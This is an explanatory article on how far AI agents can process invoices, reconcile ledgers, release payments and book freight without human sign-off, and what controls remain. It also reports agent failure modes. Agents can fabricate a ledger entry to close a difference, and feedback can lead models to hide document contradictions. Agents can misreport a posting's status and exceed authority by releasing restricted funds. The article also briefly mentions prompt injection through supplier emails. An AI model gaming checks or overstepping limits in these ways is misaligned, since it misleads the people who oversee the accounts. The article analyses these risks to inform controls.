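# AI agents that pay, reconcile invoices and book shipments without human sign-off

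## What human sign-off does in payments and freight bookings

An AI agent is a language model that chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with software tools. Companies have begun to give agents office work that ends in a binding act, such as posting an invoice to the accounts, paying a supplier or booking a truck. Traditionally, a named person signs off on these acts, meaning they approve them before they take effect. Where a company drops sign-off, the agent takes unreviewed actions, which take effect without a person having looked at the particular case.

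Approvals in purchasing and freight serve several purposes, some of which an agent can take over more easily than others. Following one purchase and one shipment from start to finish shows where these approvals occur.

### One purchase, from order to payment

Suppose a jam maker needs 20,000 glass jars at 30 cents each. A production planner asks for them, and the manager who holds the budget approves the request. This first sign-off comes before the company owes anything. The purchasing department then sends the supplier a purchase order, which fixes the item, quantity and price.

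When the jars reach the loading dock, a clerk counts them, checks for breakage and signs a receiving report. The supplier's invoice for $6,000 goes to accounts payable, the department that checks and pays what the company owes. Staff there compare the papers, the manager who approved the order confirms that the plant wanted and received what it was billed for, and an officer with authority over payments approves the invoice. Someone in the treasury then performs the payment release, the instruction to the bank or payment network to move the money, which brings the total to five sign-offs by four people.

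GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide from the audit agency of the US Congress, describes much the same sequence for federal purchases and separates two kinds of approval. Administrative approval comes from the unit that ordered or received the goods, and confirms that they arrived and met the specification. Payment authorisation comes from a designated officer, who must establish that the law permits the payment, that the budget has money for this purpose, that the goods conform to the order, that the earlier approvals exist, and that the quantities, prices and arithmetic are right. The officer does not inspect the delivery in person, so the payment authorisation is only as reliable as the earlier approvals.

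Much of the checking is a three-way match, which compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. In Oracle's business software, this match requires the quantities on all three to agree within a tolerance before the buyer can pay, according to the documentation page *Match Approval Level Options*. A two-way match leaves out the receipt, and a four-way match adds the quantity that passed inspection. With a 2% tolerance, a bill for 20,000 jars passes the match if 19,800 arrived, and the jam maker pays $60 for jars it does not have. If only 19,400 arrived, the software puts the invoice on hold, and the jam maker must release the hold before it can pay, according to Oracle's *Two-, Three-, and Four-way Matching*. The held invoice is an exception, meaning a case that fails a rule or match and needs judgement.

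Even a perfect match doesn't confirm that the money will go to the right account. The bank details come from the vendor master, the company's record of its suppliers. If a letter arrives saying that the jar supplier has changed banks, a careful clerk confirms the change with a callback, contacting the supplier through details already on file and ignoring any phone number in the letter. This approval is easy to overlook because it isn't part of any individual purchase, but one wrong entry misdirects every later payment to that supplier.

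### One shipment, from request to delivery

The jam now has to reach a supermarket's warehouse 600 miles away. The jam maker is the shipper, the firm with goods to move, and the company that physically moves them is the carrier. Often a firm called a freight broker arranges the transport by matching the shipper's goods with a carrier. Brokers generally do not handle the freight themselves, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

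On regular routes, people give much of their approval once a year, when carriers bid for contracts. *The end of "set it and forget it" pricing?* (Acocella, Caplice and Sheffi, 2022) describes how a shipper invites bids, vets the carriers over weeks or months, and ranks the winners and some backups in a list called the routing guide. When a load is ready, the shipper's software offers it to the first carrier on the list at the agreed price, then to the next if that carrier refuses. Carriers can refuse because the contracts bind neither side to a volume, so the two sides commit only when a carrier accepts a load. According to an older estimate cited in the paper, first-choice carriers take about 72% of loads and backups another 23%. The remaining 5% go to the spot market, where the shipper finds a carrier for a single trip at that day's price. When trucks are scarce, that price is typically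 35% above the contract price, so a person who approves prices has the most to do on these loads.

A broker's booking involves more people. Zipline Logistics, a broker, describes its own trade in *How a Logistics Broker Works; Step by Step "Life of a Load"*. The shipper sends an order by phone, email or data link. Before booking, the broker confirms that the carrier has a valid licence, enough insurance, a clean and suitable trailer, and a driver with enough permitted driving hours left. The two firms agree a price and record it in a rate confirmation. On the day of shipment, the broker checks the driver's name and the truck and trailer numbers, then the pallet count and destination. The driver accepts possession and liability by signing the bill of lading, the document that travels with the goods. Staff at the receiving warehouse sign it too, noting anything missing, extra or damaged.

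The carrier then sends an invoice, and the work becomes accounts payable again. The rate confirmation serves as the purchase order, and the signed bill of lading as the receiving report.

Payments and freight bookings differ most in how much time they allow for sign-off. An invoice can usually wait a day for a signature. *Latency-Aware Bid Acceptance under Operational Feasibility* (2026), which presents a benchmark for software that decides on load offers, says a typical broker has to price each offer and accept or reject it within seconds. A profitable load can still be a mistake if it uses up a scarce truck just before prices rise, or leaves the truck where little freight is going out. A person cannot weigh all that in a few seconds for every offer, which is one reason to approve carriers and price ceilings in advance.

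### What the approvals protect against

Most of these signatures confirm a fact, such as whether someone with a budget wanted the purchase, whether the goods arrived, whether the price is the agreed one, whether the payee is the real supplier, or whether the trucker at the gate is from the carrier the broker vetted. In principle, one careful checker could confirm all of these, and software with good records might do it better than a tired clerk.

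Separation of duties is the rule that no one person or system may create, approve and pay the same item. The University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual* forbids any single employee to issue a purchase order, match the receipt and the invoice to it, and authorise the payment. Without such a rule, a university can expect unauthorised purchases, improper charges and goods bought for personal use, according to UC Davis' *Internal Control Practices*. The current federal rulebook, GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, asks managers to consider separating authority over a transaction, custody of the assets and the accounting for them. It also states that this separation cannot fully stop two employees who collude.

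Of the purposes of sign-off, separation of duties is the one an agent affects most. An agent can answer the factual questions in a person's place. But a company that gives one agent the logins to raise orders, match invoices and release payments has combined the duties that the rule keeps apart, however accurate the agent is.

Some signatures do very little, though. In *Reengineering Work*, a *Harvard Business Review* article on redesigning office processes, Hammer (1990) urged managers to ask whether a signature on a purchase request is a control mechanism or a decision point, and what would happen if the manager saw only requests above $500, or none at all. A control confirms that something is true, and other evidence can often replace it. But someone has to answer for a decision, which commits the company to one of several defensible courses, such as paying extra to get a shipment there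 by Friday.

### What rules could already do, and what agents add

Companies stopped looking at every invoice long before language models. Hammer describes how Ford abolished the invoice for some of its purchases. A clerk at the dock checked each delivery against a database of orders, and the computer matched three data items, where staff had once matched 14, then prepared the cheque. Similarly, under SAP's *Evaluated Receipt Settlement (ERS)*, the supplier agrees to send no invoice, and the software posts one itself from the price in the order and the quantity received. SAP requires someone to flag the supplier in the vendor master first, so a person makes a decision about the supplier instead of checking each bill. With Microsoft's *Submit invoices to the workflow system and match product receipt lines*, a company can set up its software to match and post an imported invoice with no manual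 step.

Not all of these systems moved money. Ford's computer prepared the cheque, but accounts payable sent it. Microsoft's procedure ends with posting, which records the debt in the ledger, and releasing the payment is a later step. But an audit checklist from the University of Toledo includes a question about whether computer routines approve invoices for payment when the order, receipt and invoice match exactly. If a company lets those approved invoices go into a scheduled payment run, it pays them without anyone having checked them.

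Auditors accepted unreviewed payments on conditions. By 2000 GAO thought it virtually impossible for payment officers to review every invoice, and described a shift from checking transactions to checking the systems that process them. For small invoices, then those below $2,500, agencies could examine a random sample as long as this inequality held:

*cost of examining the sample + expected losses from errors in the rest < cost of examining every invoice*

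That reasoning also applies to agents, because it does not depend on who or what does the processing. Its weak point is the loss term, which someone has to estimate. Past error rates are a good guide only while the process that produces the errors stays the same.

Rule-based software can run without final human sign-off because people have already agreed the price, approved the supplier and set the tolerance. When something unexpected turns up, the software mostly stops. An agent also reads free text, interprets exceptions and chooses what to do next. If the jar supplier emails that the delivery was 600 short and asks for full payment now against a credit next month, matching software holds the invoice. An agent can read the email, look up what the contract provides for short deliveries and propose paying $5,820. In freight, routing-guide software can handle a carrier accepting or declining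 a load, while an agent can also handle a carrier that wants $150 more and an afternoon pickup.

This flexibility weakens the approval that people gave in advance. Someone who approves a matching rule can work out what it will do with any invoice, but nobody can do that for an agent that reads emails from outsiders. Outsiders can also plant text in those emails that the agent follows as if it were an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Accounting guidance also distinguishes between invoice matching and agents. COSO, which publishes a widely used internal-control framework, sorts uses of generative AI into eight types in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026). According to a summary by the accounting firm EisnerAmper, invoice matching falls under automated transaction processing, while agents that coordinate tasks are a separate type.

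Product descriptions are less careful about what humans still do. TCS, an IT services company, describes an agent that finds a discrepancy, consults the contract, suggests a resolution and routes it for approval, "all without human intervention", although a person presumably gives the approval. Forrester, a research firm that is fairly optimistic about agents in accounts payable, warns that many products are called "agentic" but few have real autonomy.

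### Four degrees of delegation

Asking which acts an agent completes alone is therefore more informative than asking whether a product is autonomous. The table lists four degrees of autonomy, using the jam maker's invoices and shipments as examples.

| Degree | Invoice task | Freight task | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts | Writes a query to the supplier about the 600 missing jars | Writes a request for prices to three carriers | Edits the draft and sends it |
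| The agent prepares and a person releases | Matches the invoice and sets up the payment | Picks a carrier and fills in the rate confirmation | Approves each payment or booking |
| The agent acts alone within limits | Pays matching invoices under $10,000 from suppliers already in the vendor master | Books vetted carriers on regular routes below a price ceiling | Sets the limits and handles whatever falls outside them |
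| The agent acts alone and also settles exceptions | Decides that the company owes $5,820, tells the supplier and pays | Replaces a carrier that cancels, at a higher price, and moves the delivery slot | Reviews records afterwards and can withdraw the agent's authority |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales like this to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. It adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Those levels describe how a person and an agent share a whole task, and the approver level is too coarse for payments and bookings. An "approver" deals with the agent only when it is stuck or needs a signature on a consequential action. That covers both a treasurer who releases every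 payment and one who sees only payments above $10,000, and the difference between them is most of what matters here. An "observer" has only an emergency off-switch, whereas a company that lets an agent settle exceptions may well keep the power to reverse a single decision.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, so a company can limit even a very capable agent to preparing payments for release. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act at all, which includes the tools an agent can use. An agent without a connection to the bank cannot release a payment whatever its instructions are, so withholding that connection is more reliable than telling the agent to ask first. They also worry that a disengaged approver will rubber-stamp payments. If that happens, an agent that prepares payments for release differs little in practice from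 one that pays alone.

The largest step in the table is from releasing each case to setting limits, because it moves the human check from before the act to after it. GAO's Green Book calls the first kind of check a preventive control and the second a detective control. It tells managers to consider preventive controls first, and notes that a detective control works only if the correction comes in time. The time available depends on the act. An accountant can reverse a wrong posting next week with little harm, but by then the recipient of a wrong payment may have moved the money, and a wrongly booked truck may already be on the road. A company can therefore sensibly let an agent post invoices alone but have a person release the same agent's payments.

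## Processing and reconciling invoices

Before a company can pay an invoice, its staff or software must capture the document as data, identify the supplier, choose an account code, match the invoice to the order and receipt, resolve any exception and post the result. Later, someone reconciles the ledger with the bank statement by checking that both show the same movements of money. An agent can take part in all seven steps. For each step, the company chooses between a fixed rule and the model's judgement, which handles more kinds of input but is harder to predict.

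### Reading and coding the invoice

Invoice capture usually starts with an email. The Payables Agent in Microsoft's Business Central accounting software monitors a mailbox and sends each attached PDF to a text-recognition service, according to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*. The service extracts the supplier's details, dates, line items and amounts. Zora AI, an invoice agent from the consulting firm Deloitte, can also read handwritten and irregular invoices, according to Deloitte's case study *Hands off the task, eyes on the outcome*.

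A fixed rule that the lines plus tax must equal the total catches many misreadings. If the agent reads $1,800 as $1,300 on one line, the amounts no longer add up. The rule doesn't catch a misread date or invoice number, and an invoice that never enters the system produces no error message. Microsoft's agent skips any email with more than 10 attachments, so if a supplier sends a month's bills in one email, the customer may not notice they are missing until the supplier asks for payment.

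To identify the supplier, the same agent looks for an exact match on a government registration number and compares names and addresses. When exact matching fails, it uses AI to search the supplier list and past transactions, according to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*. Unlike a registration number, which belongs to one legal entity, a name can fit several, so the typical error is to pick a supplier with a similar name. The company finds out when the right supplier asks for payment.

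If the search finds no supplier, a supervisor can tell the agent to create a supplier record from the invoice. The new record stays blocked until a person unblocks it, because companies usually approve suppliers and their bank accounts by callback, which the agent cannot do. The block also preserves some separation of duties. A company can lose that separation by giving one agent too much access, according to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026).

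The account code determines where a cost appears in the ledger, for example under packaging, repairs or equipment. A rule such as "everything from the phone company is telephone costs" works for suppliers that sell one thing. But a machine shop may bill the jam maker for a repair in March and for part of a new bottling line in April, and someone has to tell the two charges apart. Microsoft's agent suggests a code by comparing the invoice line's description with the list of accounts and with past invoices. It also suggests when to spread a cost over several months, as with a year's insurance. Microsoft warns that these suggestions can be wrong and that the system does not understand the business context as a person would.

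When an agent chooses the account code for an invoice, a rule can still limit its options. Digits, an accounting software company, found that blocking codes outside the client's own list of accounts reduced miscoding, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). But this rule can't stop the agent from picking the wrong code from the list.

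### A three-way match that fails

Suppose the jam maker orders 100 replacement parts at $50 each. The supplier bills for 100 at $52, and the dock records 96.

| Document | Quantity | Unit price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | 100 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Invoice | 100 | $52 | $5,200 |
| Receipt | 96 | – | – |

The company allows a price tolerance of 5%, so it accepts up to $52.50 on an item ordered at $50, and the supplier's price of $52 passes. The software checks quantity separately. The quantity tolerance here is zero, so the software puts the invoice on hold because the quantities don't match.

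The company has received goods worth 96 × $52 = $4,992 at the invoiced price. The other 4 × $52 = $208 remains in dispute until the parts arrive or the supplier issues a credit note, a document that reduces the bill. Some companies would pay the $4,992 now, and others would hold the whole invoice.

The invoice can pass the price test without anyone having agreed to pay $52. At the ordered price, the 96 parts would cost $4,800, so the tolerance has let through an extra $192. Having a clerk dispute the charge with the supplier may well cost more than that. But if the same supplier overcharges by 4% on every order, the software will accept it every time, and only someone who looks at the orders together will see the pattern.

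Matching software stops here, but an agent can go on to look for an explanation, and it could find several bad ones. The invoice total is 4% above the order total, so an agent that applied the price tolerance to the totals would approve all $5,200 and pay for four parts that never came. An agent could also notice that $4,992 is only $8 less than the original order, decide that the supplier had sent slightly fewer parts at a slightly higher price, and close the order as complete, so nobody would chase the missing parts. Or it might see that this supplier's last three short deliveries were followed by a second box, conclude that the missing parts are probably on their way, and release the full amount.

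Each explanation fits the three documents, but none of the documents supports it. A second receipt or a recount at the dock would be better grounds for releasing the $208. A useful agent would ask the dock for the recount and the supplier for a delivery date, then leave the hold in place until an answer arrives.

The documents can also change while the agent is working. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, includes a task with six supplier invoices to match line by line. When the agent first reads one of the goods receipts, the test corrects it to show that some units were rejected, so an invoice that had matched now has a quantity discrepancy. An agent that relies on its memory of the original receipt may post that invoice anyway. To pass, the agent must post exactly the invoices that match and list every discrepancy in its report.

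Products vary widely in how much matching they do. Microsoft's Payables Agent does not support purchase order matching, but Microsoft's *Using AI Agents to build an agent to monitor invoices* outlines a separate agent that matches invoices to orders and receipts and flags duplicates. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists a finance agent that weighs tolerances, limits, earlier invoices and the customer's own rules. Those customer rules matter most for services and partial deliveries, where the order may list nothing a clerk could count.

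### Exceptions, posting and the bank statement

An exception agent receives the failed match, the documents behind it and often the supplier's correspondence. Rules can sort exceptions by type, for example by sending every case of a missing receipt to the dock. Choosing a remedy takes more judgement. According to Forrester, agents now propose one based on the outcomes of similar past cases and send only ambiguous cases to a person. The quality of these proposals depends on the quality of the past decisions. If clerks used to approve invoices despite small shortages at the end of the quarter, the agent will have many precedents for doing the same.

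Strong models tend to fail in interpreting documents rather than in finding them. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test built on bookkeeping tasks, experts and an AI grader classified 74 failures by the test's three best models. None came from misusing a tool, and most were errors of reasoning. The models repeatedly retrieved the right documents and often calculated the right intermediate figures, then applied the wrong basis or authority. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as written permission from a donor and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. An invoice agent might similarly take a warehouse manager's "looks fine to me" as approval of a higher price. A reviewer can catch this kind of error only by opening the document and checking who wrote it.

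To post an invoice, the agent needs the approved amount, supplier, code and date. This step takes almost no judgement, and a rule can reject an entry that doesn't balance or falls in a closed month. The typical error is misjudging whether the posting happened. In *AGIBenchmark*'s invoice task, the accounting system returns "submitted" after the first posting, and the agent has to check the invoice's status and the ledger entries to find out whether it went through. An agent that takes "submitted" as success may report a pending invoice as posted, while one that takes it as failure and retries may create a duplicate.

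Reconciliation comes after the money has moved. The agent receives the bank statement and the ledger's cash account and matches their lines. Rules handle the easy matches, where the amount and reference are the same and the dates are a few days apart. Judgement helps when one bank payment covers three invoices less a credit note. Some differences are harmless, such as a payment that the company recorded on the 31st and the bank processed on the 1st, or a bank fee that nobody has entered yet. The typical error is to match two lines only because their amounts are the same. This leaves another line unmatched, perhaps a month later, when the reason is harder to trace.

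Reconciliation errors accumulate because each month starts from the previous month's balances. In 2025 the research group Penrose gave the leading models of the time a year of a real software company's accounts to close month by month. According to Public Accountant, the best were typically within 1% of a human accountant's balances after one month. By the end of the year, balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Today's models are much better, so the size of the gap is out of date, but errors still accumulate when an agent builds on its own uncorrected entries.

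### Errors that later checks can miss

A later check finds an earlier error only if it compares the entry with independent evidence. The bank statement is good evidence of how much money left the account and when, but no evidence that the company owed the money or that the entry is under the right code.

Accounting software commonly rejects a second invoice with the same number from the same supplier, but this check can miss a duplicate if the number is typed differently. The records in *kw-bench* (2026), a test of agents on real-world office tasks, include hand-typed references such as "RKC-2024-6", "rkc-2024-00008" and "RKC 2024 000054". A rule that looks for exact matches would treat "RKC-2024-6" and "RKC-2024-000006" as two different invoices.

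A three-way match will usually stop a second bill for the same goods, because the company has already matched the goods receipt to the first. A bill for electricity or legal advice may have no receipt. The company then pays twice, the ledger shows two invoices and two payments, and both payments match the bank statement. The supplier's statement of account shows the duplicate payment as a credit. A rule to catch duplicates could ignore capital letters, spaces and leading zeros in invoice numbers, and also compare supplier, date and amount. It would then flag some legitimate pairs, such as bills for two identical deliveries on one day, and the agent or a clerk would have to check the bills.

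**Two suppliers with similar names.** Suppose the jam maker buys from both Harbor Glass and Harbor Glass Supply, and the agent records an invoice from the first under the second. The amount and the code are right, and the bank statement will match the ledger because the agent paid the supplier named there. The mistake can stay hidden until Harbor Glass sends a reminder. If someone then treats the reminder as a new invoice, the company pays the same bill to two firms. Requiring a match on the registration number or bank account would prevent most of these mistakes, but it would create more exceptions for suppliers that leave these details off their invoices.

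Posting an invoice to the wrong account leaves every total intact. In *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), which tested models on accounting for crypto assets, the amount was wrong in only 198 of 4,248 runs, while 2,328 runs posted something to the wrong account. Most of those 2,328 runs produced an entry with the right number of lines but used one account in place of another. Crypto accounting is a specialised field, so the proportions may not carry over to supplier invoices. Account choice was a much smaller problem in *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), where the most closely studied model made 85 errors in selecting accounts and 202 in arithmetic. *FinBalance* gave the models a list of permitted accounts and explicit accounting policies, which may explain the difference. A company that hasn't written down its coding rules should expect more errors in account choice.

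The consequences depend on which accounts the agent confuses. If it books jar lids as labels, one budget looks slightly high and another slightly low. In a more serious case from *APEX-Accounting*, a firm that pays some costs on its clients' behalf had recorded contract lawyers' fees as its own expense instead of as an asset, which understated its profit. The models had to find this error, and at least one run missed it. A monthly comparison with the budget might reveal a large mistake of this kind, but a small one can stay in the books for years.

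An agent can make the accounts agree by recording a false entry. In the example of the 96 parts, suppose the agent posts the full $5,200 and records a payment of that amount, but the treasurer sees the short delivery and sends only $4,992. The bank balance is then $208 higher than the cash balance in the ledger. An agent told to make the two agree can add $208 to cash and label it miscellaneous income. The balances will match, but the company will have recorded income it never earned and parts it never received. The proper correction is to reduce the recorded payment to $4,992, leave $208 open on the supplier's account and ask for a credit note.

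Tumpati and colleagues found evidence that feedback can push models towards this kind of repair. They gave models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts, and asked for ledger entries and a balance sheet. Some bundles contained a deliberate contradiction, which the model was supposed to report. In one experiment, software recalculated the balance sheet from the model's entries, showed the model where its version differed and let it revise once. On bundles without a contradiction, this raised the share of exactly correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families.

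On the contradictory bundles, the same feedback made Claude Haiku 4.5 52 points worse at naming the contradiction and Qwen 3 235B 17 points worse. A message about a difference between totals encourages the model to remove the difference when it should check whether the documents are sound. The experiment had only 23 contradictory bundles, and the models are small or old by late 2026 standards. Even so, a company that rewards an agent for closing differences should check what the agent posted to close them.

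Auditors also need the agent to cite the right documents for each entry, because they can't confirm even a correct entry from the wrong ones. In the same study, 52% of the entries that had the correct account and amount cited the wrong documents. Telling the model more firmly to cite its evidence cut that rate by only 1.4 points, while removing the irrelevant documents beforehand cut it by 26.4. Limiting what the agent sees for each invoice may therefore prevent more of these errors than writing stricter instructions.

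### What deployed agents do

O'Bannon (2026), in *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI*, reports that 67% of finance teams already use AI in accounts payable, but only 39% have built an operating model for using it at scale. This use can range from reading PDFs to approving bills.

Forrester's 2026 assessment finds that automation has gone furthest in invoice capture. Many organisations already run this step without staff, including checks on tax and supplier data and a search for duplicates. Forrester also sees agents delivering meaningful value in matching and exception handling, where they can deal with service contracts and partial receipts and write a rationale for each match that an auditor can follow. Automation of supplier enquiries is advancing quickly, while fraud and risk work is less mature. Forrester calls the overall result "supervised autonomy".

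Forrester (2026) compares 15 invoice-automation products. It describes the leading systems as sorting invoices, recommending ways to resolve disputes, sending each dispute to the right people and keeping a record of the conversation. In this description, people settle the disputes.

Microsoft's Payables Agent is one of the more cautious agents. On its own, it reads the invoice, finds the supplier, suggests the codes and fills in a draft. A person must approve new suppliers and the conversion of a draft into a purchase invoice, and the agent posts nothing without explicit human approval. Microsoft intends to eventually make some of the human steps optional, depending on how the customer configures the agent.

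Deloitte's client, an unnamed global consumer products company, has gone further, moving from "low-touch" to "touchless" processing all at once. Its businesses still send invoices to the same mailboxes, where Zora AI picks them up. It identifies the supplier, business unit, currency, date and ledger code, and handles foreign tax lines with a tool Deloitte built for the purpose. It gives each piece of information a confidence score, which staff can use to decide whether an invoice needs another look. It also sends reminders about open invoices.

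According to Deloitte, 92% of the invoices now go "from input through rejection or approval without human interaction", and the target is nearly 99%. Taken literally, this means the agent approves or rejects these invoices on its own. The case study doesn't describe it releasing payments.

The number of invoices that nobody looks at is less clear. Deloitte also sells the client a managed service in which "humans review and verify the agent's recommendation". Deloitte doesn't specify in the case study whether these reviewers see only the other 8% or whether their work isn't counted as interaction. Specialists at the client write codes or corrections on some invoices, and the agent uses these to fill in the remaining fields. If they do this before the invoice reaches the mailbox, it can still count as touchless even though a person has made the hardest decision. Deloitte also reports large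 savings in time and staff, but it is describing its own product.

In a July account of its own operations, Microsoft (2026) claims less autonomy for AI. The account covers work that Microsoft outsources, such as processing orders and agreements, but not supplier invoices. When a customer emails to change a contract, for instance, AI now reads the message and attachments on arrival and assigns them to the right person. Previously, the email might have waited for someone to open it. AI also validates data, creates cases and runs compliance checks, while people handle judgement calls and exceptions. AI agents assist with more than 75% of cases. Microsoft has converted about a quarter of these processes so far and plans to reach 80% by its 2028 financial year.

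### Why touchless rates are hard to compare

A touchless rate is the share of invoices that pass through a stated set of steps without a person handling them. Vendors often quote the share without listing the steps. Stampli's *Why touchless AP is a myth* defines the term to cover everything from receipt to payment, and estimates that only 20–30% of invoices at a typical mid-sized company are simple enough to be processed that way. Stampli gives no data for this estimate, and it has reason to choose a low number because it sells a rival product that keeps people in the process. But its definition covers more steps than Deloitte's, so both figures could be right.

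| Source | Figure | What it counts | Where a person remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 92% | One client's invoices, from input to approval or rejection | Staff review recommendations, to an unstated extent |
| Stampli | 20–30% | Estimated share of simple invoices, from receipt to payment | The other 70–80% |
| Microsoft | Over 75% | Business cases in which an agent assists | Judgement and exceptions |

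The same system can have very different touchless rates depending on the definition. Suppose the jam maker receives 1,000 invoices, and its agent captures 950 of them without help. Of the 600 invoices that have a purchase order, the agent matches and approves 540 on its own. Of the 400 that don't, it approves 160 on its own. The jam maker could truthfully report a touchless rate of 95% for capture, 90% for invoices with an order, or 70% for all invoices up to approval. If the agent also rejects 50 invoices on its own and the company counts them, as Deloitte does, the last figure rises to 75%. The rate from receipt to payment is zero if the treasurer releases every payment by hand.

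The mix of invoices affects the rate as much as the steps do. If the jam maker's purchasing department starts using purchase orders for 900 of its 1,000 purchases, the same agent with the same success rates will approve 850 invoices, 810 with purchase orders and 40 without. The rate up to approval will rise from 70% to 85%. A manufacturer that buys the same parts every week is therefore likely to report a higher rate than a law firm, even with a worse agent.

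An acceptance rate can also be mistaken for a touchless rate. Stampli cites a claim by its competitor Ramp that approvers accept more than 90% of the recommendations from Ramp's AI. A person has to see a recommendation to accept it, so this figure measures how often approvers agree with the AI, not how often it acts without review.

None of these rates measures accuracy. An invoice counts as touchless if the agent explains away the four missing parts and approves $5,200, but not if it holds the invoice and asks dock staff for a recount. A company that sets a 99% touchless target therefore rewards the agent for approving such invoices, unless it also samples the untouched ones and counts the duplicates, wrong suppliers and wrong codes among them.

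## Preparing and releasing payments

To pay a posted invoice, a company has to select it from the approved invoices, build a payment batch, release the batch and confirm settlement, meaning that the money has reached the supplier's bank. A batch is a group of payments sent together, often once or twice a week. A vendor might describe an agent as "running payments" even if it only selects invoices and builds batches, so buyers may want to find out who or what releases the money.

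### From approved invoice to settled payment

Suppose the jam maker pays its suppliers every Thursday. A clerk enters criteria such as the due date, and the software selects the approved invoices that meet them. In Oracle's *Paying Invoices in Payment Batches*, the software then builds the payments and lists them in a preliminary register. Until the software formats the batch as a file for the bank, staff can block a supplier or an invoice, change an amount, or add an invoice the software left out.

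Selecting invoices takes some judgement. If the jar supplier offers 2% off for early payment, the jam maker saves $120 on a $6,000 invoice by paying now, but it may need the cash for wages on Friday. Every invoice on the list has already been approved, so a mistake here usually means paying too early or too late. Mistakes in building the batch can be worse. The software combines the invoices owed to each supplier, picks an account to pay from and copies the supplier's bank details from the vendor master. If those details are wrong, the money can go to the wrong account.

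Weel's *What is Batch Payments*, a help page for spending software, distinguishes approving an invoice, which confirms that the expense is valid, from approving a batch, which confirms that the customer is ready for the money to leave its account. An approver who objects to one invoice can remove it and approve the rest, according to Weel's *How do I approve a batch payment*. Declining the batch sends every invoice back to the queue. If the batch is set to "Pay now", Weel starts paying as soon as the approver approves it.

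Banks can require their own approvals. U.S. Bank's *Confirm Approve Batch(es)* shows an online portal where payroll and other batches wait with the status "Approval Required - 1" until the customer has given every required approval. The portal is a good place for a human check because an agent working in the accounting software can't approve anything there without a login.

After a payment is released, someone still has to confirm that it settled. Coupa, which sells purchasing and payment software, lists six payment statuses in its technical documentation: draft, approved, initiated, in progress, completed successfully and completed with errors. As with posting, an agent that misreads "in progress" may pay twice, or it may tell the supplier that the money has arrived when the bank is about to reject the payment because the account is closed.

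| Act | What an agent could do | Who can still stop the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting invoices | Choose what to pay this week | Accounts payable staff, by removing the invoice or blocking the supplier |
| Building the batch | Group the payments and fill in accounts and dates | Staff, by editing the batch, or the approver, by declining it |
| Releasing the batch | Approve it and send the instruction | The treasurer or a second approver at the bank, by withholding approval |
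| Confirming settlement | Check the status and record the result | The bank, if it has not yet processed the payment |

### What Coupa's payment agent does

Coupa (2026) announced in August that its Payment Batch Creation Agent "autonomously ran fourteen payment batches" in its first five weeks in production. The batches contained 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, PYMNTS's article on the announcement, adds that a person or a separate system has to approve the release before the money moves.

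These accounts conflict only if "ran" includes release, and Coupa's announcement doesn't specify who released the money. Coupa's other material fits PYMNTS's reading better. Coupa's *Real Data. Real AI. Real Results* lists the product as the "Autonomous Invoice Payment Batch Creation Agent", next to a similar agent for employees' expenses. Coupa's *May 2026 Product Release* (2026) describes its payment and expense agents as automating tasks such as "payment batching". Coupa's payment records also have separate "approved" and "initiated" statuses, although the "approved" status alone doesn't show whether a person or a rule gave the approval.

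The evidence therefore suggests that the agent chooses which approved invoices to include in a payment run and prepares the batch, but someone or something else releases it.

Whether a person or a system approves the batch makes a big difference. If the jam maker's treasurer approves each batch, a person sees every payment, at least as a line in a list. If a rule approves every batch below a certain total, the company makes unreviewed payments even though the agent released none of them. Coupa's totals would look the same in both cases.

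Even a human approver may not look closely. The average batch contained 171 payments worth about $1.4 million in total, or about $8,400 each. A treasurer who spent 30 seconds on each payment would need almost an hour and a half per batch. A busy treasurer will probably look at the total, the largest payments and any new suppliers, which is a reasonable way to catch a few big mistakes but not many small ones.

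It is also unclear how many customers the figures cover. Bacudo (2026), in *Coupa launches largest AI release for procurement teams*, attributes all 14 batches to one customer. Coupa is less specific, giving the totals first and then one company's savings in staff time. A single company could easily produce 14 batches in five weeks, just under three a week, so Bacudo may be right. The volumes show that the agent was in real use but not how accurate it was, because Coupa doesn't report how many payments a reviewer removed or how many turned out to be wrong.

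Coupa has built other agents for the work around the batch. *The Agentic Enterprise Is Here* (Lombardo, 2026) describes one that catches early-payment discounts before they expire, another that screens suppliers' banking documents for manipulation before an account goes live, and a third that answers questions about a payment's status. A company that uses all three has automated most of the work before and after the release, so approving the release may be the only time a person looks at a payment.

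### Agents that release payments alone

Coupa's *AI Agents for Procurement* (2026) advises companies to let agents complete routine, low-risk steps and to require human approval for high-value or sensitive decisions. It also warns that an agent allowed to initiate payments can act on incomplete data or a misunderstood request.

SAP comes closer to describing an agent that releases money. SAP's *Autonomous Finance* describes an agent that handles payment requests arriving by email or in documents, "triggering payments" and reporting on their progress. Triggering a payment could mean instructing the bank or starting an approval process. The description gives no limit on the amount and mentions no approver. Oracle's *Payments Agent for Payment Options, Offers, and Execution* is more specific about its agent, which guides users in scheduling and monitoring payment runs.

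Beery, a vice president at Visa, makes the boldest claim, writing in *AI agents and security* that agents in some global pilots "have been responsible for full payment flows within pre-set parameters". Beery doesn't name the companies or state the parameters. The only example is a freight broker whose agents delivered a quote in about an hour instead of several days, and Beery merely assumes that the payment could be just as quick. In the most advanced pilots, Beery writes, an agent can't spend without an auditable record of human approval, which might cover a single payment or a month's budget.

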